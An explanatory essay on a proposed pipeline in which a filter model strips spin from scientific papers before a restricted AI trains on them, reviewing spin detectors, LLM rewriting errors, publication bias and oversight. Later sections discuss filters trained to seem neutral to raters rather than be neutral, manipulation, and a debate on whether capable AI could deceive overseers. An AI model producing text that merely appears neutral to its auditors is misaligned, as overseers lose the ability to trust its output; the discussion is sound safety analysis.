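Some of these checks use handwritten rules. Others use BERT, a family of language models, fine-tuned on examples a person labelled. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million weights. DeSpin's best scores are below. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score.

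| Check | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the planned main outcome | Fine-tuned model | 0.88 |
| Find the outcomes reported | Fine-tuned model | 0.79 |
| Decide whether two outcomes match | Fine-tuned model | 0.90 |
| Link an outcome to its significance level | Fine-tuned model | 0.94 |
| Find significance levels | Rules | 0.98 |
| Find claims that treatments are similar | Rules | 0.86 |
| Find comparisons within one group | Rules | 0.80 |

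None of these checks involves the authors' motives. The rule for equivalence is little more than a set of word patterns, but it would probably have caught "at least as effective" in the breast cancer abstract.

Koroleva and colleagues give no score for how well DeSpin detects spin overall, so the table doesn't include one. Errors can also build up, because the program can't match an outcome it failed to find. More than a quarter of the sentences it flags as comparisons within one group are something else. For these reasons, the researchers designed DeSpin to show possible spin to a person, who makes the final decision.

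#### Matching outcomes

Matching outcomes is the only check that researchers have tried with both small specialised models and somewhat larger general ones. Ajdovec and colleagues used four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the largest that would fit on their single graphics card. They did the work in 2024 and 2025, so these models are also old by now.

The method was to ask a model whether a reported outcome matched the planned one, then compare the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its next token. A cut-off chosen with labelled examples turned these probabilities into a decision. On 2,496 test pairs, the best single model had an F1 of 0.75. A majority vote of three models had an F1 of 0.78 and classified 90% of the pairs correctly. Always answering "no match" would have been correct for 79% of the pairs, so F1 is a better measure here than accuracy.

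Much simpler programs came close. One that only compared word stems scored 0.65, and a vote of three simple methods scored 0.70.

The much smaller BERT models had scored 0.87 to 0.90 in Koroleva, Kamath and Paroubek (2019), *Measuring semantic similarity of clinical trial outcomes using deep pre-trained language representations*. Their test was easier, because they had not removed duplicate pairs and some test pairs might have appeared in the training data. They fine-tuned their models on many more labelled examples, whereas Ajdovec and colleagues used only 300 pairs, to choose their prompts and cut-offs. The comparison still suggests that, for a narrow task, labelled examples can make up for a large difference in model size.

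Ajdovec and colleagues found three recurring kinds of mistake in one of their models. It failed to interpret medical terms and abbreviations, misread long sentences, and counted outcomes as matches when the paper had only partly reported them. For example, "pain" is not a match for "pain severity and knee range of motion". Telling the model that every component had to be present reduced the last kind of error, but another of their models applied the instruction so strictly that it missed two-thirds of the true matches.

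None of these errors came from misunderstanding persuasion. Koroleva and colleagues found further evidence that vocabulary was the obstacle. When they added other names for the same outcome, such as abbreviations and the names of measuring tools, their best model's F1 rose from 0.90 to 0.93.

#### Comparing a conclusion with its abstract

A general model can also find spin without being asked about it. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) assembled the 250 cancer trials that Windisch later reused. They asked three OpenAI models whether each trial had met its main goal, first showing them only the conclusions and later the whole abstract. If a model judges from the conclusions alone that a failed trial succeeded, the conclusions are probably misleading.

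This happened in ten trials with o1, the best model. Six of the conclusions didn't mention the main outcome, one reported a benefit in a subgroup, and one didn't distinguish between main and secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms, because their conclusions correctly named the better treatment but nothing o1 was given identified it as the control. Among ten failed trials that o1 had judged correctly from the start, only one conclusion left out the overall result for the main outcome.

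A more capable model is harder to mislead, so the method gives fewer warnings of spin when it uses one. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified about 22 failed trials as successes when it read only the conclusions, compared with about 12 for o1. It might therefore be better to use a weaker model to read the conclusions and a stronger one to check the whole abstract. Koechli and colleagues did not test this combination or measure how much spin their method missed.

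Their approach fits a broader proposal in Wright (2022), *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*. Wright argued that true-or-false fact checking misses the subtle ways people change scientific information when they retell it. A program should instead find two texts about the same finding and measure how their information differs. For a filter, the two texts could be a paper's results and its conclusion.

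### What small detectors still depend on

A small detector learns from human-written pre-training text and human labels. BERT's developers trained it on 3.3 billion words of general text. BioBERT and SciBERT are versions of BERT for scientific writing. Koroleva and colleagues report that BioBERT's developers added 18 billion words of biomedical text to BERT's general text, and that SciBERT's developers added 3.1 billion words of scientific text. BioBERT did best on most of DeSpin's tasks, but SciBERT did best at finding reported outcomes.

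These models were therefore trained on a great deal of human writing, including papers full of the rhetoric that the pipeline is meant to remove. That would be true even without the general text. They probably represent much less about people than a current general model does, but their scores on matching outcomes don't show how much less.

One person made the labels in DeSpin, with advice from medical experts. Labelling is slow, and some kinds of spin are rare. In 180 abstracts, Koroleva and colleagues found only 72 statements that two treatments were similar.

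Researchers can save this labour by having large models write the labels. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for exaggeration in machine-learning papers, using 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers. Eight language models, the largest with 120 billion weights, picked out the evidence for each claim and scored from 0 to 1 how far its wording went beyond that evidence. They scored each claim again with the paper's peer reviews as extra input, which raised the scores by only 0.03 on average.

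James and colleagues then fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights on these labels. They measured agreement with the panel's average score on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best small model improved from 0.32 to 0.58, while much larger models without this training reached at most 0.49.

This does not show that the small model was better at finding exaggeration, because it was graded against scores from the same panel used to train it. If the panel tended to miss some kind of exaggeration, the small model could miss it too without scoring lower. Only two people checked the panel's scores, on 30 claims. Their agreement with the panel was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

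The small model did respond to how strongly a claim was worded. James and colleagues rewrote a claim from one paper in several ways without changing the evidence. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A cautious version that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The model's explanations compared the words with the evidence and did not mention what the authors wanted.

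This experiment shows that a large model's judgments can be useful to a filter even if the large model never reads most of the papers. It doesn't show that a system without a model of people could do the job, because the 8-billion-weight model is still a general language model and its labels came from other general models.

### Which tasks need a general model?

The dependence claim is weakest where a filter can compare a paper with something definite, such as a registered outcome, a p-value or the stated design of a trial. Small models and rules already do much of this work, and their known errors involve vocabulary and grammar more than psychology. Koroleva and colleagues leave the last step to people, which also fits Kumar and Garrabrant's condition that humans or systems without human models should specify the task. Checking flagged sentences would take people far less time than rewriting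 whole papers.

Generality is harder to replace. DeSpin covers three types of spin in one kind of medical study, and its developers doubted that it would work elsewhere. They pointed out that other sciences may have no equivalent of a trial outcome, so someone would have to work out what spin looks like in each field and then label thousands of examples. A general model avoids most of this work. Perlis needed only a definition and a list of categories, although medical researchers had spent years developing them.

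If large models write the labels for small detectors, the dependence claim is still true in a weaker form, because a general model is needed to build the filter but not to run it. For producing those labels, Yun and colleagues' results suggest asking directly whether a particular conclusion follows from a particular result, and avoiding general questions about how good a treatment seems, because spin shifts the answers.

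The claim is most plausible for framing in fields where nobody records a plan in advance, as with the chemist who reports a catalyst's performance at only one temperature. A capable general model seems the most likely system to work out whether such a choice was innocent, but none of these experiments tested one on such a case.

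## Can a model rewrite a paper without adding a slant of its own?

A filter that finds a slanted passage has to replace it, and the replacement can mislead too. Models that rewrite scientific text often state its claims more firmly than the original does, though one of the newest often states them less firmly. Templates leave less room for such shifts, but models still make mistakes in the entries that take the most judgment.

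### Neutralising sentences on Wikipedia

Wikipedia requires a "neutral point of view", and editors who fix a slanted sentence often cite this rule in the note they save with the change. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) searched 15 years of edits for such notes and collected about 180,000 pairs of sentences from before and after the edits. In a sample of 500 pairs, 58% of the edits removed loaded wording, for example by changing "pilfered from" to "based on". Another 25% changed how believable a claim sounded, for example by changing books "revealing" a conspiracy to books "alleging" one.

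Pryzant and colleagues trained small networks on these pairs, then tested them on sentences in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. The best system produced the editor's exact sentence 45.8% of the time. Just deleting the word the detector flagged matched the editor 38.2% of the time, so most of the success came from finding the word rather than writing a better one.

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested general language models on the same collection without special training. The best combination of model and prompt correctly judged whether sentences were slanted in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting Wikipedia's policy in the prompt made no significant difference. The models relied heavily on loaded words. For example, they flagged a sentence that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. Papers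 often report other people's claims, so a filter that made this mistake would damage a lot of accurate text.

GPT-4 then rewrote 200 slanted sentences. It removed 79% of the words the editors had removed (recall), but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also cut (precision). It changed an average of 13.9 words per sentence, compared with the editors' 3.8, and added more words than it removed. In the simplest setup, telling it to change only what was necessary raised precision from 37% to 47% but lowered recall from 77% to 67%.

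Some of the surplus edits were improvements. Where one editor had changed a statement that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions to the stronger "treats", GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". Other edits didn't help, such as when one of GPT-4's versions replaced "noted", describing a photographer, with a longer phrase that was just as slanted.

Members of the public still chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral one in about 70% of comparisons. Readers' choices are a poor guide here, because readers may be responding to smoother prose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 specialists to compare passages from papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. The specialists rated the polished versions as clearer but also more exciting, which is a fault in a text meant to be neutral.

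### Summaries and paraphrases that claim too much

In the largest test on scientific papers, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a result in the present tense or recommended an action. In one trial, two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

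The table shows how many texts had a generalised conclusion when the models summarised 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the models that received it, the request not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (the number of generalised summaries divided by the number of others). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning an error may make a model more likely to commit it, but they did not test this. Claude was the exception, as none of its three versions generalised significantly more than the original abstracts did.

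People did much better. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves, while the odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the specialists'.

Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as a generalisation even if later research supports the broader claim. For a restricted model, though, that change turns a report on one group of patients into a general law. Unlike a neutralised paper, a summary also has to leave things out.

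Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, avoided the second problem by asking five newer models, most of them small, to paraphrase single sentences. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases of scientific findings were more or less certain than the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4 nano changed the certainty least, and it mostly kept the original verbs and phrases such as "We find".

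A pipeline that neutralises a passage and then fills in a template rewrites it twice, which could add more slant. When the models repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, one Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of them after the first pass and 40% after the fifth. With scientific findings, most of the distortion came in the first pass.

No simple setting stops models from adding a slant. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions when they turned off the randomness in how models choose words, and recommended doing so. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word made the distortion worse. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it.

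### A new model that claims too little

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found the opposite fault. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. They then checked the revisions for ungrounded qualifications, sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the material the model had.

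GPT-6 Astra added the most such sentences. Its versions of paragraphs analysing results had 1.30 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%, stating that they did not hold or that nobody had shown them. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

The models saw only one paragraph at a time, so two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the retractions they checked corrected overstated claims, as a filter should, but most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader.

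The instructions strongly affected how many qualifications the models added. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model qualified claims more than the originals did. Polishing still isn't safe, because it leaves overstatements in place and the researchers' main measures would not detect a lost "may". When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many qualifications as it did for peer review. It added fewer when they asked it to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants, and that wording is probably the best starting point for a filter.

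Qualifications were most common when the prompt mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns. Caution that serves to forestall criticism is also rhetoric, so a filter that writes this way replaces the authors' persuasion with its own.

In a part of the experiment that closely resembles the pipeline, another model reduced 16 papers to evidence sheets, which listed the methods and every result but none of the authors' interpretations. GPT-6 Astra then wrote discussion paragraphs from these sheets, and every paragraph contained at least one ungrounded qualification. Giving the restricted model the sheets themselves would therefore be better than having a model turn them back into prose.

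### What Knowledge Units keep

The Knowledge Units of Project Alexandria are a more structured kind of evidence sheet. Schuhmann and colleagues make them in four steps:

1. A program splits the paper into passages of about 200 to 500 tokens.
2. A language model reads each passage, along with a few worked examples and instructions not to copy the wording.
3. The model lists the entities in the passage (such as a drug, a planet or a theorem), the attributes of each one and the relationships between them. It also writes a short summary of the context.
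4. For a long paper, the model sees the previous ten units as well, so that it keeps using the same names for the same things.

Each unit also contains numerical fingerprints of the source sentences, which link it to the original text.

Schuhmann and colleagues estimate that the units keep about 95% of a paper's facts. They base this on a multiple-choice test, with questions that a model wrote from the original texts. On abstracts in medicine, computer science and mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 92% to 94% when given the units, 95% to 97% when given the originals, and 42% to 59% when given neither.

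Most of the original wording disappeared. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, less than 1% of five-word runs appeared in both the abstract and the unit. But the slant sometimes remained, and a filter could even score higher on the test by keeping it.

One question about the unorthodox theory of the Moon's orbit presupposes that the theory agrees with the evidence, although that was the author's judgment, and is about what follows from the agreement. A filter that recorded the agreement as the author's opinion would earn no extra marks here, and one that left it out might lose a mark.

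The test also misses lost uncertainty. The correct answer to the same question is that tidal friction "may not" be the main influence on the Earth and Moon, and none of the other three options is that it definitely isn't. A unit that had changed "may not be" to "is not" would therefore still lead to the right answer.

### Error rates in fixed templates

Knowledge Units let the model decide which entities and relationships to record, but a fixed template removes that choice. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (August 2026) tested seven leading models on 18 papers about how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. For each measurement, the models had to fill in seven fields, including temperature, species, method and binding strength.

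With instructions written by an expert, GPT-5.5 got 4.3% of the entries wrong. The average error rate was 7.4% for the best three models and 13.6% for the other four. The models were about 99% correct on the binding strengths themselves, but only 80.7% correct on which form of the protein had been measured.

This weakness could add spin that wasn't in the original paper. A correct estimate attached to the wrong population or dose is an unjustified extrapolation, and nothing in the record would look odd. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction using the SciEx Framework* (Li, Sadekar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of error in older models. When a paper discussed two viruses close together, the models sometimes assigned one virus's experimental conditions to the other. The task was harder because it included reading values from graphs, and F1 scores ranged from only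 0.18 to 0.38.

The answers also varied between runs. Romanov and colleagues ran every extraction five times, and 19.2% of the entries were right in some runs and wrong in others. Disagreement can at least help people choose which entries to check. In several entries where nearly all the models differed from the human reference data, the mistake turned out to be in the reference data.

These error rates come from papers on a technical measurement that gave the authors little reason to exaggerate. Romanov and colleagues did not test whether a model fills in a template differently when the text around the numbers is full of spin.

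### Three ways for a rewrite to fail

A rewrite can keep a slant, add one or delete uncertainty that belonged there. The table gives an example of each.

| Failure | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Slant kept | The author says the Moon's behaviour agrees with his theory "very well" | The Moon's behaviour agrees with the theory |
| Slant added | A procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" | The procedure is "a safe and effective treatment option" |
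| Uncertainty deleted | Lung disease is one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray | Lung disease is the explanation |

The Moon example is a Knowledge Unit, the vein example is a DeepSeek summary from Peters and Chin-Yee, and the X-ray example is a Qwen3 8B paraphrase from Belem and colleagues.

A filter that makes few changes will keep more of a paper's slant, as happened when Yun and colleagues' models simplified abstracts and passed on the spin, but a filter that rewrites freely has more chances to add slant of its own. If its developers tell it to remove subjective language, it may delete a "possibly" that the evidence justifies, and if they tell it to be careful, it may add doubt to sound results.

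### Why hedges are the hard case

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "suggests", that limits how firmly a writer supports a claim. Suppose a paper states that a compound "may slow the disease". The writer might have real doubt, in which case the filter should keep the hedge. The writer might have added it to placate a reviewer despite strong evidence, in which case the filter could state the finding plainly. Or the writer might be using it to mention a benefit without any evidence. The filter should then remove the whole claim, because deleting only the hedge would present speculation as a finding.

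Neutralising a sentence can also mean adding a hedge. One Wikipedia editor changed a claim about what a new downtown "will bring back" to what "its promoters hope" it will bring back. Pryzant and colleagues' detector used a list of hedges as one of its clues to bias. That may suit an encyclopedia, where needless doubt can undermine an established fact, but the same clue could lead a filter to strip ordinary caution from scientific papers.

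There is no standard amount of hedging to aim for. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that nearly all articles in most fields contain hedges, and that claims are weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. A filter that applied one level of confidence to every field would make sociology sound too certain or mathematics too doubtful. People also disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two sentences was more certain, agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

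A template can replace a hedge about statistical doubt with an estimate and its interval. But if the doubt is about a mechanism or an interpretation, such as what drives the Moon's orbit, the filter must either keep the authors' wording or judge the strength of the evidence itself. Judging the evidence would settle many cases without guessing at the authors' motives, but it takes expertise in every field the filter covers. So for hedges, the dependence claim is right that the filter needs a capable general model, though more for its scientific knowledge than for its understanding of people.

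### What a proper test would measure

A good test would use pairs of papers that report identical results, one with spin and one without. Boutron and colleagues' abstracts are a useful model, but their two versions report partly different results, so researchers would need to write new pairs. If the filter works, its outputs for the two papers in a pair should match, and a judge who sees only the outputs should be unable to tell which paper had the spin. The test also needs papers with no slant, to show how much the filter damages text that was already sound.

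Questions that check whether facts survive should come from a paper's tables and protocols instead of its prose. They should cover unfavourable results and experimental conditions as well as the main findings. Exact matches are a better measure than general similarity, which can hide serious errors. Ateia, Kruschwitz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Information Extraction to Support Scientific Literature Research and Publication Workflows*, scored older models on 122 papers. Free-text answers had similarity scores near 0.90, but fewer than a quarter of the entries with fixed categories were correct. Schuhmann and colleagues found that an abstract with its words shuffled scored higher on one similarity measure (0.89) than a Knowledge Unit did (0.82).

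Changes in certainty need two scores, one for claims that became stronger and one for claims that became weaker, because the two could cancel out in an average. Belem and colleagues' method could produce these scores. A model compares the original and the rewrite, unlabeled, in both orders. The model's judgments matched the human consensus better than a typical individual's did. But the original may be overstated, so experts would also have to compare a sample of the claims with the full evidence, as the doctoral students in Liao and colleagues' study did.

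A judge's preferences can distort the results. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns, and lower scores once the researchers removed only the qualifications. Human readers found the same rewrites harder to read. Developers who tuned a filter to score well with an AI judge could end up training it to write defensively. No judge, human or AI, would notice traits that pass to the restricted model through text that looks neutral.

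The most important thing to measure is whether the filter's errors lean in one direction across the whole collection. A restricted model trained on a million records can tolerate many scattered mistakes, because they partly cancel out. But if the filter consistently makes positive findings sound firmer, the restricted model will learn the added certainty as a fact about the world.

Combining several models helps with errors that the models don't share. Romanov and colleagues had models check papers on lab-grown brain tissue for which details they reported. A vote among five different models matched the human reviewers' shared answers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of one model. But a vote cannot correct a bias that the models share, and most of the models in Belem and colleagues' experiment leaned towards greater certainty.

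## Does the pipeline remove human-modelling or only move it?

Even a filter that made no mistakes would contain a detailed model of people, so whether the pipeline removes human-modelling depends on which parts of the system are counted. The restricted model alone should contain less of it, because the cleaned records contain fewer attempts at persuasion than the original papers. The whole pipeline contains as much as before, because the filter still has its model of people, which now affects everything the restricted model reads.

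Information theory lends the narrower boundary some support. The mutual information between two things, written I, is how much knowing one of them reveals about the other. If the restricted model can learn about people only from the cleaned records, then

I(people; restricted model) ≤ I(people; cleaned records).

The restricted model cannot get more information about people from the records than they contain, however much the filter has. In principle, then, the filter can have a rich human model while the restricted model has almost none. But this limit is useful only if the records contain little information about people and the restricted model has no other source of it.

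### Where knowledge of people can sit

| Place | What it contains | How it could reach the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter model | A broad human model from pre-training | Through its choices of wording and emphasis |
| Designers of the template and labels | Their views on which facts matter | Through the fields, and the examples used to train detectors |
| Cleaned records | Traces of what people funded, published and studied | Directly, as training text |
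| Users' questions | What the people asking want and assume | In the prompt, after training |

The template's designers can pass on human priorities through the fields they choose. A field for "statistically significant, yes or no" would reveal to the restricted model that people care about a particular threshold, even if every entry were correct.

Users' questions are harder to control because they arrive after the papers have been cleaned. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the motives behind them. A transit system is for passengers, and an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever designed it. A user who asks for a blood pressure drug that patients will keep taking reveals that patients often stop taking theirs. The pipeline could put questions through a template too, but it could not remove this fact without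 changing the request.

### Auditing the answers and auditing the filter

Moving the human model does help people audit the restricted model's answers, because that model would have little idea what its inspectors find convincing.

But the filter needs an audit too, and the natural way to do one is to read samples of its output and judge whether they look neutral. The filter has a good model of what looks neutral to people, so passing this test is weak evidence that the text is neutral. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry now applies to the filter, one step earlier in the pipeline.

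This could happen even if nothing in the filter aims to deceive. If developers reward a filter during training whenever raters call its text neutral, training favours text that seems neutral to raters, whether or not it is. The pressure is weaker if developers only use the ratings to choose between finished filters. But a general language model has usually already been trained with rewards for text that people prefer, so some of the stronger pressure has acted before anyone builds the pipeline. Readers' preference for GPT-4's heavily altered Wikipedia sentences also suggests that appearance is a poor guide to neutrality.

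The filter is still easier to audit than the transit system in Kumar and Garrabrant's example, because an auditor can check a record's numbers, doses and outcomes against the paper's tables and the trial's protocol. There is no similar reference for checking framing. If developers correct everything they can check and use human ratings for the rest, human approval will influence the filter's choices about framing more than its other choices.

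### The other worries

Moving human-modelling into the filter seems most useful for preventing manipulation, which requires both a good psychological model and an opportunity to use it. The restricted model would talk to scientists every day but lack much of the psychology. The filter would have that psychology but could affect people only through the records, provided that developers keep the two models apart.

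Moving human-modelling into the filter replaces one danger from bugs with a milder one. A programming error in the restricted model is less likely to produce behaviour that depends on human preferences, but an error in the filter still could. OpenAI researchers once accidentally flipped the sign of a reward while fine-tuning GPT-2, and the model learned to write fluent text of the kind its raters scored lowest. A filter with the same bug might write polished, heavily slanted records. People could catch this by reading a few pages, but they might miss a subtler error.

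Neither model is much exposed to threats, because neither would act to satisfy human values. For mind crime, the main change is how often the human model runs, since the filter would read each paper once, whereas the restricted model might answer questions for years.

Moving human-modelling out of the scientific AI and into the language model that strips the rhetoric may do little to prevent unexpected agents, because a system might acquire goals without predicting people. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* traces goals to the scientific work itself. Nobody can list in advance the steps that will cure cancer, so developers have to specify the task by its outcome. The obstacles along the way are new and varied, so a system that reliably gets past them must be choosing its actions by whether they lead to that outcome. This argument doesn't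 require the system to know about people. It applies to an AI that carries out projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but is much less convincing for one that only answers questions about chemistry.

### What cleaning leaves behind

A perfectly neutral record still describes a study that somebody chose to pay for, finish and publish.

#### Funding and publication

*Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) followed 347 trials that ethics committees in four countries approved in 2016. Companies sponsored about half of them. Of the company-sponsored trials, 85% tested drugs and 1% tested behavioural treatments, compared with 36% and 20% of the other trials. A model trained on records of these trials would have far more evidence about drugs than about behavioural treatments, and might learn this imbalance as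 a fact about medicine when it partly reflects who sponsored the trials.

About eight and a half years after approval, 20.5% of the trials had no results available (8.3% for company sponsors and 33.7% for other sponsors). No filter can recover unreleased results, but 53 of the 71 trials without results were in a registry, so a pipeline could at least record that they had existed.

The missing results are not a random sample. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, notes that trials without significant results are more likely to go unpublished, mainly because investigators and sponsors don't submit them.

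Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, measured how much this kind of choice distorts the numbers in medical abstracts, using 326,060 z-scores, one from each abstract. A z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Surprisingly few of the z-scores fell between those two values.

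To estimate how many non-significant results were missing, Chen and colleagues assumed that results well past the significance threshold were all equally likely to appear, whatever their size. They worked out which true effects could have produced those results, then calculated how many non-significant results the same effects should have produced. They estimated that significant results were about 7 to 25 times as likely as non-significant ones to appear in an abstract. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* also found results bunched just past the threshold.

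Reported results just short of significance, with z-scores slightly below 1.96, are rare, and no law of biology produces that gap. A network trained to predict the estimate and uncertainty fields would do so more accurately if it learned this pattern. It would then have a very small model of people, one that predicts what authors and editors choose to report and would be of little use for manipulation.

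The restricted model would be worse at science if it didn't learn how people decide what to publish. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a trial reported that treatment to clear MRSA, a resistant bacterium, from patients' bodies cut the rate of infection by 30%, with an interval from 4% to 48%. Corrected for selective publication, their best estimate is a cut of about 20%, and an exact repeat of the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant benefit. A system has to represent people's publishing decisions to make this correction. If the restricted model doesn't represent them, the filter or the developers must.

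*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that some selective reporting cannot be distinguished from honest reporting using the published numbers alone. If researchers are more likely to report results that probably reflect large true effects, the published numbers look the same as if everyone reported everything and large effects were more common. An auditor with only the cleaned records cannot tell these two cases apart.

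#### Studies about people

Some studies are about people's beliefs and choices, so an accurate record of their findings is knowledge about people. Boutron and colleagues' experiment on spin would fit the template. The intervention is an abstract with spin, the comparator is an abstract of the same trial without it, and the outcome is how beneficial clinicians think the treatment is. The estimate is that spin raises their rating by 0.71 points on a ten-point scale. This record contains no rhetoric, but it shows how to make a treatment seem more beneficial to clinicians.

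Developers could delete such studies by topic, as others have done with biological hazards, but the topic has no clear boundary. About 10% of the trials that Speich and colleagues followed tested behavioural treatments, which a medical AI might well need to know about. Another 44% used a placebo, and working out why would soon lead a model to the idea that patients' expectations affect how they feel.

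#### Traces of the author

Rewriting removes much of an author's style. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained programs to recognise authors, then had a small language model rewrite the texts to sound clear and professional. The table shows how often a program designed to detect style identified the right author.

| Texts | Authors to choose from | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
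| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The news articles remained easy to attribute because each journalist wrote about a regular subject. Scientists do too, so cleaned papers would probably be closer to news articles than to blogs in how easy they are to attribute.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, found that subject matter helps identify scientists. They gave a language model a paper's title and abstract with the names of five possible authors. It ranked the true author first 69% of the time when the other four came from a broad pool of researchers, and 42% when they worked on similar topics. Guessing would give 20%. Gloire and Mitra attribute the remaining success to how researchers frame problems. But the model saw the authors' own wording, so style may have helped.

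Neither experiment tested structured claims. Recognising an author also does not amount to a dangerous human model, since it gives little information about what would persuade anyone. In practice, removing an author's voice from a record can leave the author's choices of subject in place, and framing begins with those choices.

### Is the move worth making?

A defender of the pipeline can accept all these traces and still prefer it to training one powerful model on everything. The filter can be less capable than the restricted model, because it needs to read a paper well, while the restricted model might have to design an experiment no person has thought of. Developers can freeze the filter's weights, run it once over the collection and switch it off. They can check its work against the sources for as long as they like before training the restricted model. General language models exist anyway,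 so using one as a filter adds little to the number of systems that model people.

This case depends on the filter being the weaker model. If the dependence claim holds for framing, developers will tend to choose the most capable filter they can get for the hardest papers, and its errors may be too subtle for them to find.

The restricted model would also depend on one filter's interpretation of the scientific literature. That literature is biased in many directions because rival groups exaggerate rival theories. A single filter replaces this variety with one set of tendencies. Malik and Awan found that rewriting made texts by different authors more alike in style. Whether it also makes their scientific slant more alike is untested, but a filter that misinterprets one kind of evidence will probably do so in every paper that uses it.

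The restricted model would be poor at detecting any rhetoric the filter missed. A human scientist who reads that a treatment is "promising" can take into account that its inventors wrote the paper. A model that represents little about authors' interests cannot do this, so it needs cleaner data than a general model would. Reducing what the restricted model represents about people therefore increases its reliance on the filter, which represents a great deal about them.

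On balance, moving human-modelling into the filter looks worthwhile for reducing manipulation and for auditing scientific answers, as long as developers can check most of the filter's work without judging whether its output sounds neutral. This is realistic for registered trials, which have protocols, but much less so in fields without them.

### Does avoiding human models give up oversight?

In a 2021 discussion, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, disagreed about how much safety would be lost by building a system without human models. Garrabrant's main reason for wanting such a system had changed since the essay, and he now stressed that it would be easier to oversee. He thought that with decades of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a model was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a model that was thinking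 about people was trying to manipulate them or to help them legitimately. Ruling out all human-modelling would set a limit that people could check.

Shah agreed that the line between helping and manipulating is harder to police, but he was more optimistic that people could do it. He also saw a cost in ruling out human models. People can train an AI by judging its reasoning as well as its results, but judging the reasoning gives the AI information about the people doing it. Shah suggested, using a number he admitted was invented, that this might give a physics system ten times as much information about people. It would make almost no difference for a sales system, because sales already involves so much psychology.

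Without that feedback, a system has to discover how to reason, and may do so in ways people cannot follow. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger but wasn't sure which danger was greater. He thought researchers should work on both because no existing plan satisfied him. Shah thought training with human oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to work, and he would not have put resources into the alternative.

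Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat more intelligent than people could not carry out a plan to deceive them if it knew nothing about them. But a vastly more intelligent system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people, and could do so quickly. Garrabrant answered that he did not want to rely on such systems forever.

The dispute affects the pipeline's two models differently. Developers can give the filter as much human feedback as they like, subject to the problem with audits. The restricted model learns by predicting records, so nobody judges its reasoning during training. Shah's objection therefore applies to the restricted model, which is the more capable of the two.

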